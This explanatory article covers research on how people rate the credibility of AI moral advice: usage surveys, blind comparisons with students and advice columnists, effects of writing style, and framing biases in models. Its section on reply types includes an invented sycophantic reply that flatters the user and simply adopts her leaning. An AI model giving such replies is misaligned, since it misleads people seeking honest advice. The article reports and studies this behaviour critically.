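# How people judge the credibility of AI moral verdicts and AI neutrality

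## What it means to find a moral verdict credible

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. It is built on a large language model, a statistical model trained on an enormous body of text to predict which words come next. A model with only that training will continue any text it gets, helpfully or not, so developers train it further. In the classic method, the model writes several answers to the same question, people mark the ones they prefer, and training makes answers of that kind more likely. Developers now use other models for part of the grading. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes how the company did this for relationship advice. Claude wrote two replies to an invented situation, and a second copy of Claude graded them against a written statement of how the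 assistant should behave.

People ask AI assistants moral questions as well as practical ones, and the reply often contains a moral verdict, which is a statement that an action is right, wrong, permitted or required in a given case. A verdict's credibility is how far a person considers it, or its source, worth believing, whether or not the verdict is correct or the source has good judgment.

If developers train a model to give answers that people like, and people in an experiment then rate those answers highly, the ratings partly show that the training worked. High ratings alone are not evidence that the advice is good.

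### How many people ask

About half of US adults use chatbots and one in ten use them for emotional support, according to *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Advice seems to be a more common use than emotional support, at least among people who already use the tools. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 43% of US chatbot users turn to them for major decisions. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) examined the 27% of internet-using US adults who use AI for social or emotional purposes, and found that 38% of them had sought personal advice from AI in the previous six months. Slides on the same poll from the Imagining the Digital Future Center give a higher figure, 53%, for seeking AI advice on difficult situations with other people.

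In Britain, 18% of adults aged 16 to 75 had asked AI for advice about personal problems by July 2025, according to Ipsos' *Public opinion towards AI* (2025). *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) found that 31% of people who use chatbots at least weekly use them for personal and emotional support, including help with important decisions. Its figures are probably too high for the country as a whole, because its 2,002 respondents came from an online panel and 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in an Ipsos survey for the BBC that it cites. Figures from small samples of paid research participants can be even higher. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% of the 121 participants asked a chatbot about personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week.

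None of these figures measures moral questions alone. The closest is Enock and Margetts's finding that 25% of weekly users have "deep and meaningful" conversations at least occasionally, but their question gave religion and morality as examples alongside politics and music. Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and found that about 6% sought personal guidance. Health, careers, relationships and money made up 76% of those guidance conversations, and ethics shared the rest with legal questions, parenting, spirituality and personal development. That share understates how often morality comes up, because Anthropic filed each conversation under its most prominent topic and excluded requests for opinions in general terms, such as whether eating meat is wrong. A question about whether to forgive an unfaithful husband, for example, would presumably count as relationships.

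### One dilemma and five replies

Suppose Ruth discovers her brother has worked for cash for two years while claiming unemployment benefit. He has two young children. She tells an AI assistant the story, adds that she is inclined to keep quiet, and asks whether she should report him.

A committed answer states which option the assistant thinks right:

> I think you should report him, but you should tell him first so that he has a chance to come forward on his own. If he refuses, you should still report him. He has taken money meant for people who can't find work, and being his sister doesn't oblige you to help him hide it.

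A balanced answer gives the case for each side and endorses neither:

> Both choices are defensible. Reporting him would stop a fraud that other people are paying for and hold him to the standard you'd apply to a stranger. Keeping quiet would spare his children a sudden loss of income and protect a relationship you may not be able to repair. People who put fairness first and people who put loyalty first reach different conclusions.

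Declared neutrality is shorter, because the assistant takes no side and leaves out the arguments too:

> This is a very personal decision, and I don't take sides on questions like this. Only you can know what is right for you and your family.

In a refusal, the assistant declines to answer at all:

> I can't help with this. You could contact a solicitor or an advice service.

The last kind of reply shows sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with or affirmation of the user, including of the user's actions:

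> You obviously love your brother so much, and your instinct is exactly right. Family comes first. Nobody could blame you for staying out of it, and you have nothing to feel guilty about.

Real replies mix these types. An assistant might set out both sides for three paragraphs and then lean slightly towards one. Even the balanced reply above ends with loyalty, and some readers would take that as a hint that the assistant favours it. Researchers call this perceived slant, meaning how far readers think an answer favours one political or moral side.

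Sycophancy is also hard to spot from a single reply, because a thoughtful friend might give Ruth the same advice to keep quiet. The reply is sycophantic because the verdict follows her leaning. If she had leaned towards reporting, the assistant would have praised her courage instead. A researcher can check for this by changing the leaning in the question and seeing whether the verdict changes with it. An experiment that compared the sycophantic reply with the balanced one would mix up two differences, since the sycophantic reply takes a stand and agrees with Ruth, while the balanced reply does neither.

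### Four things that studies measure

Suppose Ruth has read one of these replies. There are at least four ways to ask whether she found it credible, and the answers can differ.

The simplest is rated quality. Ruth rates the reply on a scale. For instance, she might rate her agreement with a statement about how convincing the advice was, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree").

Trust is about the source more than the text. Performance trust is the belief that a system is capable and reliable, while moral trust is the belief that it is honest and has integrity. Ruth might think that the assistant knows the benefit rules better than any solicitor and still suspect that it flatters its customers. In practice, people may not separate the two. In *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 758 people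 to imagine taking moral dilemmas to a chatbot. Those who found the chatbot more likeable also thought it better able to tell right from wrong, and so did those who thought it more intelligent. The link with intelligence is what one would expect if seeming intelligent made a chatbot seem more moral, but a correlation within one questionnaire about imagined conversations cannot show that it does.

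Stated trust also depends heavily on the question and on who answers it. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens how much they trusted AI to make ethical decisions, 23% answered a great deal or a fair amount, and 64% not much or not at all. The question was about making decisions, which is a bigger role than giving advice, and respondents had no particular advice to judge. Enock and Margetts found that 38% of their respondents trusted chatbots at least somewhat on personal relationships, compared with 90% who trusted friends and family. Yet in a poll by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, more than half of British adults who had asked AI for personal or relationship advice said it was more helpful than friends or family, according to Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*. The people who had asked AI were presumably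 those who expected it to help.

Reliance is how far a person's own judgment or action moves towards the advice. The easy way to measure it is to ask people. Rainie and Anderson report that 73% of US chatbot users say they follow AI recommendations always, most of the time or sometimes. But "sometimes" is vague, and people can't always report accurately what changed their minds. A better method is to record what Ruth intends before she reads the reply and what she does afterwards.

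Finally, people may be willing to return to an assistant, which matters most to the companies and may have little to do with the rest. Ruth could go back every evening to an assistant whose advice she never takes, because it makes her feel better. Bad experiences do drive people away, though. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 51% of users had abandoned a particular chatbot over poor or inaccurate answers. Among Enock and Margetts' respondents, the odds of trusting chatbots were roughly three to four and a half times as high for weekly users as for everyone else, but a single survey can't establish whether trust leads to regular use or results from it.

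An experiment on charitable giving shows most clearly that these measures can give different results. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The researchers randomly assigned people to discuss the decision first with ChatGPT, with another participant or with nobody. Differences between the groups therefore reflect the adviser (or luck), not the kind of person who chooses to consult an AI. The researchers also preregistered the study, which means they recorded their plan in advance so that they could not later choose an analysis because they liked its result.

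Participants rated ChatGPT as more trustworthy than the human advisers (Cohen's d = 0.92) and its advice as better (d = 0.89). Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.9 means that about four in five people who talked to ChatGPT gave a higher rating than the human advisers' average.

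People donated an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The margin of error on each average is about £4, so the study could have missed a small effect. An effect as large as the one on the ratings would have changed the average donation by roughly £20.

### Why a moral verdict is hard to check

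People can check a weather forecast against the weather. If an app predicts sun and it rains, the user notices, and after a month or two has a fair idea of how reliable the app is. Most advice can be checked a little like this, and even a financial adviser's recommendations eventually produce returns that the client can judge.

Moral verdicts usually cannot be checked against a known correct answer. If Ruth reports her brother for benefit fraud and he never speaks to her again, that does not show that reporting him was wrong, and a lack of bad consequences would not show that it was right. Philosophers disagree about whether there are objective moral truths, but even if there are, nobody has an independent way to find out what they are. Two-thirds of the chatbot users in Rainie and Anderson's survey said that they check the accuracy of answers against other sources. Ruth could check the penalties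 for benefit fraud this way, but not whether loyalty to her brother outweighs them.

There are exceptions. Nearly everyone agrees that it is wrong to rob a passer-by at gunpoint, and an assistant that approved of it would fail an obvious test. But people don't need a verdict when agreement is that broad, and they mostly seek advice on cases where it is lacking.

So people can instead ask whether the reasons sound careful, whether the source seems honest, or whether the verdict matches what they already thought. A sycophantic AI can pass the last test by agreeing with them. Consistency would be a more demanding test, but people can't check it in a single conversation. Maier and colleagues put the donation question directly to the model behind their adviser 20 times, and each time it gave the whole £97 to charity. In live conversations, when the same model suggested an amount, the average was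 about £37, close to what the human advisers suggested. Participants who saw only the suggestion in their own conversation had no way of knowing that the model answered differently when asked directly.

Researchers have no answer key for moral verdicts either, so their experiments can show that people find a verdict credible or act on it, but not that they are right to do so.

### The comparative moral Turing test

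One response is to compare the machine with human beings instead of with a correct answer. In the ordinary Turing test, a computer passes if human judges cannot tell its answers from a person's. Allen and colleagues proposed a moral version in 2000, in which the judges try to tell a machine from a person by talking with both about morality. They also considered a variant based on descriptions of what the machine and the person did, since a machine could talk well about morality without behaving well.

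A flaw in both versions is that a machine could fail by giving consistently wiser or kinder answers than a person, because judges would learn to pick it out. Allen and colleagues therefore suggested a comparative moral Turing test, in which judges say which set of answers is morally better instead of guessing who wrote them. The machine passes if judges rate its answers at least as good as the human's, even if everyone can tell which is which.

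Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran both kinds of test on the same people. Participants read ten pairs of short passages, one by a student and one by GPT-4, about why an act was or was not wrong. They first compared the passages without knowing that a machine had written any of them. This was a blind rating, meaning that raters aren't told who or what wrote the text. Blind ratings avoid the algorithm aversion that a source label might trigger. Algorithm aversion is the preference for a human's judgment over an algorithm's even when the algorithm's is as good or better, and a source label is a statement, true or false, that a text comes from a human or from an AI. After the comparison, the researchers revealed that one passage in each pair came from a computer and asked participants which one.

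GPT-4 passed the comparative test, because participants preferred its passages on almost every measure, but it failed the detection test, because they identified its passages more often than chance. The researchers had predicted in their preregistration that people would be unable to tell the difference, so half of their forecast was wrong. They suggest that people may have recognized GPT-4's answers because the answers seemed better, a flaw in the detection test that the comparative test was meant to avoid.

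Whether a machine passes also depends on which humans it has to match. Aharoni and colleagues took their human passages from undergraduates on an introductory philosophy course and kept the best ones. Those passages are a reasonable substitute for the views of a sensible acquaintance, but not for those of a priest, a judge or a friend who has known Ruth's family for thirty years.

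## Blind comparisons of AI and human moral judgments

Researchers running blind comparisons often remove phrases that would reveal who wrote an answer, such as a chatbot's reference to itself as an AI. In the best-known experiments on moral questions, the AI's answers did at least as well as the human ones. The size of the AI's lead depends a good deal on who the humans were and how the researchers measured the difference.

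### Students and the general public

The 299 US adults who completed Aharoni and colleagues' survey roughly matched the country in age, gender and ethnicity, and 286 of them passed the attention checks. For each of the ten pairs of passages, they answered ten questions, such as which writer seemed more trustworthy and which response they agreed with more. They could also say they had no preference. Scores on each question ranged from −10, for a person who picked GPT-4's passage every time, to +10, for a person who always picked the student's.

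GPT-4's biggest lead was on intelligence, where on average people picked it in about three more pairs than they picked the student (a score of about −3). Its lead was about two pairs on rationality and agreement, one and a half on trustworthiness, and one on virtue and fairness. Neither side had a reliable lead on compassion, emotion or bias. The researchers call the overall effect large (r = −0.64), but r here measures how consistently people leaned the same way, and most of them leaned only slightly. The median overall score was −1.4; a person who preferred GPT-4 in five pairs, the student in four and neither in one would score −1.

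Half of the passages were about harmful acts such as robbery at gunpoint, and half about breaches of convention such as eating with one's fingers in a restaurant. Few people would dispute the verdict on the harmful acts, so raters of those passages were mostly judging how well the writer explained it. GPT-4's lead was larger on the harmful acts than on the breaches of convention.

Before mentioning computers, the researchers asked participants who had written the passages. Only seven people suggested a machine, so the comparison was effectively blind. In the detection test that followed, the typical participant correctly identified GPT-4's passage seven times out of ten.

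*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) replaced the students with a representative sample of Americans and used an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 501 US adults rated the model's moral explanations as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than those of other participants, and agreed with its judgments more often. The differences were small. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) found a narrower advantage for models of the same generation. People agreed with them more than with humans only in the most troubling dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to save five others.

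### Professional columnists

Newspaper advice columnists are a harder test for AI than students are, because they give advice for a living and their editors presumably think they are good at it.

For *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) took five questions from each of ten well-known advice columns. One was The Ethicist in the *New York Times*, but others were about etiquette or office life, so many of the questions were only loosely moral. About 400 people each read one question with the columnist's answer and an answer from ChatGPT running GPT-4. They chose ChatGPT's answer as more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, and as better overall.

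ChatGPT's answers were also twice as long, averaging 281 words to the columnist's 142. The researchers repeated the survey with about 400 new people and told ChatGPT to keep within the columnist's word count. People still favored ChatGPT's answers on every question. The test statistics imply that about 73% of people thought its answer was better, ranging from about 69% for empathy to about 77% for completeness. When the researchers then revealed that a computer had written one of the answers, 49% of people correctly identified which one, about the same as guessing.

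The other comparisons with professionals used only The Ethicist. Its author, Kwame Anthony Appiah, is a professor of philosophy and law at New York University and probably the strongest human adviser compared with AI in this literature. In Dillion and colleagues' second study, 900 people rated his advice and GPT-4o's on 50 dilemmas. According to The Decoder, they rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, but the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

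The first study in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) has the most closely matched human and AI replies. The researchers gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a model of his style and had it answer 20 letters from his column. The median reply was 323 words for GPT-4 and 322 for Appiah, according to an earlier working paper on the same study, *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023). In one letter, a man admits that he has a trust fund paying $25,000 a month and that his spouse of ten years, a doctor who works long hours, thinks he is a consultant. GPT-4 replied that he had denied his spouse the chance to make informed choices about their life, including how hard to work, and encouraged him to confess.

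The 187 participants were 100 people from an online survey platform, 69 MBA students at the Wharton School and 18 experts (four pastors, a rabbi and 13 academics). The researchers asked them to imagine they had written the letter. Some rated single replies for usefulness from 1 to 7, while others saw both replies and had to choose the more useful one.

Terwiesch and Meincke report almost identical average ratings for Appiah and GPT-4: 5.05 and 5.06 in the online group, 4.27 and 4.21 among the MBA students, and 4.94 and 4.92 among the experts. After adjusting for differences between raters and between dilemmas, Meincke and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah, with a margin of error from 0.26 points lower to 0.48 points higher. Readers could therefore have found Appiah's advice slightly more useful, but not much more.

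Participants chose the machine 57% of the time. The share was 59.6% in the online group, 55.5% among the experts and 51.3% among the MBA students, and only the online group's preference was statistically significant. That group preferred the machine even though its members gave the two advisers the same average rating. This can happen because a forced choice counts a slight preference as much as a strong one, so a difference too small to show on a seven-point scale can still decide many choices. In the blind part of the team's second, larger experiment, which used the same letters, GPT-4's share was 53.7%.

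### From higher ratings to better advice

In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the conclusion that GPT-4 gives better moral advice than students and most columnists, and advice as good as Appiah's. Appiah may think for a long time before he reaches an answer, and someone who reads it quickly may have trouble accepting it. Marcus called it "wrongheaded" to treat the average verdict of casual online raters as more reliable than Appiah's judgment.

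In the Wharton study, online participants who chose between replies took a median of 29 minutes to complete about ten dilemmas. Each dilemma included a letter and two replies of more than 300 words each, so roughly three minutes per dilemma was long enough to read everything once but left little time to reconsider a first reaction.

Terwiesch and Meincke's defence is that most ethical dilemmas have no single best answer, so the person who has to act on the advice should judge it. That is a sensible way to measure whether advice is useful, but a less reliable way to measure whether it is right. If Ruth wants to hear that she needn't report her brother, she may well rate a reply that says so as very useful. The raters were also only imagining that they had the problem, and a man who has actually deceived his spouse for a decade might judge the advice to confess differently.

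The same paper acknowledges two factors that favour GPT-4. First, averages penalize controversial advice. For example, a reply that half of readers rate 7 and half rate 1 averages 4, which is lower than a bland reply that everyone rates 5. Second, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on human feedback, which probably pushed it towards agreeable answers and away from controversial ones, so its high ratings may partly reflect that training.

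Good writing may also have raised some of the ratings. Terwiesch told Scientific American that it is hard to separate the appeal of a model's moral advice from its delivery, because a persuasive writer can convince readers that the advice is good. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes GPT-4's advantage over the students to style.

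#### Would experts judge differently?

One way to answer Marcus is to ask people who know more about ethics, but the Wharton panel is too small to settle much. Only 11 experts chose between replies, making 110 choices in total. Given the margin of error, their 55.5% could be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters, so the experts may have clearly preferred Appiah, clearly preferred GPT-4, or had no preference.

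Terwiesch and Meincke admit that they chose the panel somewhat arbitrarily, mostly through their own contacts, and that it left out other religions, but they doubt that a different panel would have reached fundamentally different results. They also respond to the objection that random clicking would have produced a tie too. The experts each received $250, those comparing replies spent a median of 39 minutes on the task, and almost all of them remarked on how hard it was to tell which advice came from the AI. This is convincing evidence that they took the task seriously, but careful experts can still disagree, and the opinions of 11 are a poor guide to what ethicists in general would think.

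Research in a related field offers some support. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians who didn't know the source of each reply rated GPT-4's answers to letters in a Swedish newspaper's advice column as comparable to or better than those of the newspaper's experts. However, the letters asked for psychological advice, which clinicians can check against treatment research.

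#### Stronger human opponents

The human answers in these experiments could have been weaker. Aharoni and colleagues chose them from 68 students' responses, partly by how far two trained raters agreed with them, but kept GPT-4's first answer to each question. Still, the students were only writing a few sentences for a survey, and the researchers suggest using graduate students or lecturers in philosophy for a harder test.

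In the second experiment of *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), 12 professional philosophers, 22 members of the public and six language models answered questions about 12 short moral scenarios. For each scenario, the researchers kept the best answer from a philosopher and the best from a member of the public. Then 586 people from an online platform compared answers in pairs. The questions referred to both writers as "participants", with no hint that either might be a machine. Raters judged which writer was better at spotting the morally relevant facts, weighing them, explaining why they mattered, reaching a clear conclusion and noticing what information was missing.

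The philosophers did no better than the public on any of the five. Kilov and colleagues take this to suggest that the public reasoned about as well as the philosophers. But the philosophers may have reasoned better without the raters noticing, in which case a preference for GPT-4 among similar raters would be weak evidence of how well it reasons. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and the same doubt applies to every result in this section that comes from lay raters.

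Another problem is that a tie with Appiah only shows that AI can match one man's column, and he would presumably advise a friend differently from a newspaper reader whom he cannot question. Terwiesch and Meincke acknowledge that they tested 20 of his columns, not his ability as an adviser, and claim only that AI would do the columnist's job equally well. They also told GPT-4 to write like him, and its training data probably included his earlier columns. To some extent, then, readers were comparing Appiah with an imitation of him, so it is not surprising that they found the two equally useful. Howe and colleagues used ten columns without asking for an imitation, and found a much larger lead for AI.

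#### Familiar and unfamiliar dilemmas

If a model's training data included a letter and the columnist's reply, the model may be repeating a good answer instead of working one out. Meincke and colleagues avoided this by using letters published after OpenAI had finished the model. They point out that some letters in Dillion and colleagues' study predate the end of GPT-4o's training data. Howe and colleagues' study probably has the same problem, because its questions go back to November 2019 and GPT-4's training data ran to September 2021. Meincke and colleagues' study, which avoided the problem, also found the smallest AI lead over professionals. This may be a coincidence, since the study differed from the others in several ways, including its imitation of the columnist's style.

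Published dilemmas may also help a model because somebody has already cut them down to the facts that matter. Real requests for advice are messier. Ruth's message might mention her brother's new van, an argument at Christmas and her mother's health, and an adviser has to work out which of these, if any, matter to the question of benefit fraud.

Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments comparing AI models with members of the public. In the first, which used 12 scenarios from published research, all six models did as well as the public or better on all five skills. The second used unpublished scenarios, with the morally loaded words removed and the important facts mixed with irrelevant ones. The researchers scored the answers with a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses, much as chess ratings do. At spotting the relevant facts in the published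 scenarios, GPT-4o would beat a member of the public about 58% of the time. In the new scenarios its lead disappeared, and three other models fell behind the public. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would win about 41% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Flash 45% and DeepSeek V3 47%.

The models were no worse than people at giving reasons or drawing conclusions, so their weakness seems to be in noticing what matters. But the scenarios in the second experiment were both new and more cluttered, different people wrote the human answers, and most raters came from Britain rather than North America. It is therefore unclear whether the models lost their lead because they could no longer draw on familiar cases or because the extra detail misled them. In either case, success on newspaper letters may not carry over to the questions people actually type.

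### Newer models

All of these models are old. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and the comparisons with students and columnists used no model newer than GPT-4o, from 2024. Publication dates can make the data seem more recent than it is. Meincke and colleagues' paper appeared in March 2026, but they collected the data for the first study in September and October 2023.

Raters have also generally preferred AI answers in at least two related tasks. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Gives Advice*, tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on 50 requests from Reddit for help with self-discipline. The 161 raters all gave advice as part of their jobs, and included teachers, therapists, coaches and human resources staff. Without knowing the sources, they rated both models' replies above Reddit's top-voted comment, including for effectiveness, clarity and support. Because the older posts could have been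 in the training data, three of the researchers also rated replies to 20 posts from November 2025, and they again rated GPT-4o above the top comment.

However, raters ranked GPT-5 and GPT-4o about equally for overall effectiveness and scored GPT-5 slightly lower on most individual scales. A model that is better at mathematics or programming is evidently not always a more appealing adviser, so a new model will not necessarily extend AI's lead over humans. These posts were also about how to stick to one's plans, which is rarely a moral question.

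*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI proposals for a third option in moral dilemmas that offered two. Each proposal was either a compromise between the two options or a way of reframing the problem. Graduate students and people with graduate degrees wrote the human proposals, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 wrote the others. Evaluators preferred the human compromise in 29% of comparisons with the models' proposals, and the human reframing in 24%.

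Three philosophy specialists also scored the reframings against ethical checklists, and the models again did better. GPT-5 scored 93 out of 100 for respecting duties and rules, compared with 77 for the human writers, and led by 11 points on consequences and 16 on virtue. The specialists had written the checklists themselves, and answers that cover many points, which language models are good at producing, tend to score well on checklists. On feasibility, the human reframings did about as well as GPT-5's, better than Qwen's and much worse than Claude's. Choi and colleagues tested only the text, and a proposal that reads well can still be hard to carry out.

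Neither experiment repeats the comparison with Appiah, so the near-tie in usefulness and the 57% apply only to GPT-4. The less flattering result is also dated. The newest model in Kilov and colleagues' experiments was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and a current assistant may be much better at picking out the facts that matter from a long, rambling message.

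## What in the text raters respond to

One of the ten pairs of passages in Aharoni and colleagues' survey is about a man who robs a passerby at gunpoint to get money for drugs. A student wrote one passage and GPT-4 the other, and both condemn him. The student wrote that he had "hurt an innocent man" and robbed a hard-working person "just to feed his addiction". GPT-4 wrote that he had violated the passerby's "right to safety and personal autonomy", and that spending the money on drugs "perpetuates a cycle of addiction and harm". The two arguments are nearly the same, but GPT-4's sounds more educated. A rater who preferred GPT-4's passage might have been responding to the reasoning, the prose or both.

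### Style, length and vocabulary

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, published in November 2025 in the same journal as the original study, argues that writing style made the LLM's answers seem morally superior. In the original study, Aharoni and colleagues had tried to limit this problem by correcting grammatical slips on both sides and removing phrases such as "In my opinion", which opened almost all of GPT-4's answers. GPT-4's answers were at first much longer than the students', so the researchers set a 600-character limit. The final passages still averaged 405 characters for GPT-4 and 324 for the students, because the researchers didn't want to push the model too far from its normal way of writing.

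Participants noticed these differences. Once they knew that a computer had written one passage in each pair, 70% said the passages differed in word choice, 70% said they differed in length, and 48% mentioned how rational the explanation was. But this question came after the ratings and was about how the passages differed, not why people had preferred one.

If style explains GPT-4's whole lead, the original result still shows which passages people prefer, and GPT-4 still passes the comparative moral Turing test, which depends only on ratings. But the ratings would not be evidence that GPT-4 reasons better about morality than a first-year philosophy student.

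GPT-4 was rated furthest ahead on intelligence and had no lead on compassion, so its prose did not simply make the writer seem better in every way. But style alone could still explain this pattern, because formal prose can make a writer seem both clever and a little cold.

Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah did in his column, which The Decoder reports could explain part, but not all, of its higher ratings. Counting moral and positive words misses most of what makes up a style, including sentence length, structure and tone, so the rest of the difference shouldn't be credited to better reasoning. The moral words can also reflect the substance of an answer, since one that considers more people's interests will probably contain more of them.

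It is better to hold some of these features constant. ChatGPT kept its lead over the columnists when Howe and colleagues held it to their word count, so length can't have been the main reason for that lead. Meincke and colleagues matched both length and style, and GPT-4's lead in usefulness almost disappeared.

One would expect that result if style accounts for much of AI's usual advantage. But some of the other columnists may be easier to beat than Appiah, and the sample of his writing showed GPT-4 how he argues as well as his style.

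### Contradictions that one answer hides

Some faults don't show in a single answer, however closely someone reads it. Suppose Ruth asks an assistant, "Should I report my brother?" and receives this invented reply:

> No, I don't think you should report him. What he has done is wrong, and you're right to be angry. But a report would hurt two young children who have done nothing wrong, and you can press him to stop in a way no investigator could.

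Now suppose that she had instead asked, "Should I keep quiet about my brother?"

> No, I think you should report him. It's natural to find this hard when you love him and worry about his children. But he has had two years to stop, and what he's doing is hurting other people. If a stranger did this, you would want someone to report them.

Each reply takes the other side seriously, gives reasons and reaches a clear conclusion. A rater might give either one a 6 out of 7 for usefulness. Comparing them shows that the verdict depended on how Ruth phrased the question. In the blind comparisons with students and columnists, raters saw only one AI answer to each dilemma, so this kind of inconsistency could not lower the ratings.

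Real models do contradict themselves in this way. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Most of the models tended to answer "no", whatever "no" meant in each case. In one experiment, the models and 491 people answered everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, switching between asking about doing something and asking about not doing it shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the four models' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7 points.

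Cheung and colleagues also found that the models had a stronger omission bias than people, meaning a preference for doing nothing even when that causes as much harm as acting, or more. In their first experiment, 285 Americans and the four models answered 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems that set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to leave a job you hate but that helps many people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to change anything. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it only meant carrying on as before, 404 Media reports.

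People were more consistent than the models, although the models do better in most blind ratings. It is unclear how much this matters to the people who take the advice. Maier told PsyPost that the team had studied only the advice, not how users react to it (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). Ruth would presumably notice the contradiction if she saw both replies, but she has no reason to ask the question twice.

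#### Where the biases come from

The training that makes a chatbot pleasant to use may also cause these biases. Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot showed both biases strongly. The version trained only to predict text did not, and neither did Centaur, which other researchers had trained further on data from psychology experiments. This evidence comes from one family of models. A possible explanation is that people who grade answers one at a time can reward tact, caution and clear writing but can't penalize an answer for contradicting another they never see. Maier similarly concludes that developers need to test for inconsistency directly, because asking people how good the answers are will not reveal it.

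#### Later tests

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested eight models on 218 dilemmas, each in two versions that reverse what happens if nobody intervenes. In one version of a dilemma, a friend will put down a badly injured deer only if you tell him to. In the other, he will do it unless you stop him. A model that answers "no" to both "Will you have him do it?" and "Will you stop him?" leaves the deer to suffer in one version and lets it die in the other. The share of dilemmas with two such answers ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B, one of the smaller models. The 6% understates Gemini's inconsistency, because it intervened in both versions of another 23% of dilemmas.

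These rates overstate how often models contradict themselves on ordinary dilemmas. Lee and colleagues kept only cases on which an AI model gave conflicting answers when playing five kinds of moral philosopher. The average rate on those cases was about 30%, compared with 17% for a random sample of all the cases they had written. Inaction was also always the "no" answer, so the design can't separate a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no".

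*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates several of these possibilities, using 20 dilemmas and more than 1.3 million answers from ten newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Huang varied whether the question asked about approving or opposing an action, which answer came first, and whether the answers were "yes" and "no" or neutral labels such as A and B. An effect of 0 means a feature made no difference, and 1 is the largest possible effect.

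Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, had a bias of 0.91 towards "no". Of this, 0.70 came from the word itself and 0.21 from its being the last option. GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased on the usual check, but with neutral labels it had a bias of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. It would tend to agree with Ruth that she should report her brother and, if she asked separately, that she should keep quiet. Newer models were not consistently better, although Claude Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting had only small biases of every kind.

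Huang's other results are more reassuring. The models' positions were much more stable when they rated each option on a scale instead of answering yes or no. Huang also let them state a decision in their own words and had a separate model record which option they had chosen. These decisions agreed well with the ratings (median correlation 0.87). The contradictions may therefore come largely from forcing a complicated view into one word, which most people don't ask a chatbot to do. But Huang's free-text prompts described both courses of action, while someone in Ruth's position often asks about only one, so these results don't show whether long replies to one-sided questions are equally stable.

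### Hard choices with predictable answers

Admitting that a question is hard could also make an answer seem careful. *Crocodile Tears* (Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu, 2025) examined whether this admission matches what models choose, using an existing psychological test with three kinds of choice. A tragic trade-off is between two sacred values, which people treat as moral commitments rather than preferences. In one example, the head of a company can afford to make a factory safer for its workers or to reduce its pollution, but not both. A taboo trade-off is between a sacred value and an ordinary one, such as safety and profit. A routine trade-off involves only ordinary values, such as a higher salary and a shorter commute.

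GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.2 each took the test 15 times. Their average difficulty rating was 4.69 for the tragic choices and 4.93 for the routine ones, but only 2.30 for the taboo ones. In the routine choices, they most often selected the noncommittal midpoint of the scale. In the tragic choices, they favored worker safety (or flood prevention, in the other version of the test) in 52 of 60 trials, selected the midpoint in six and favored the opposite side in two. Hubbard and colleagues report that people who take the test split about evenly.

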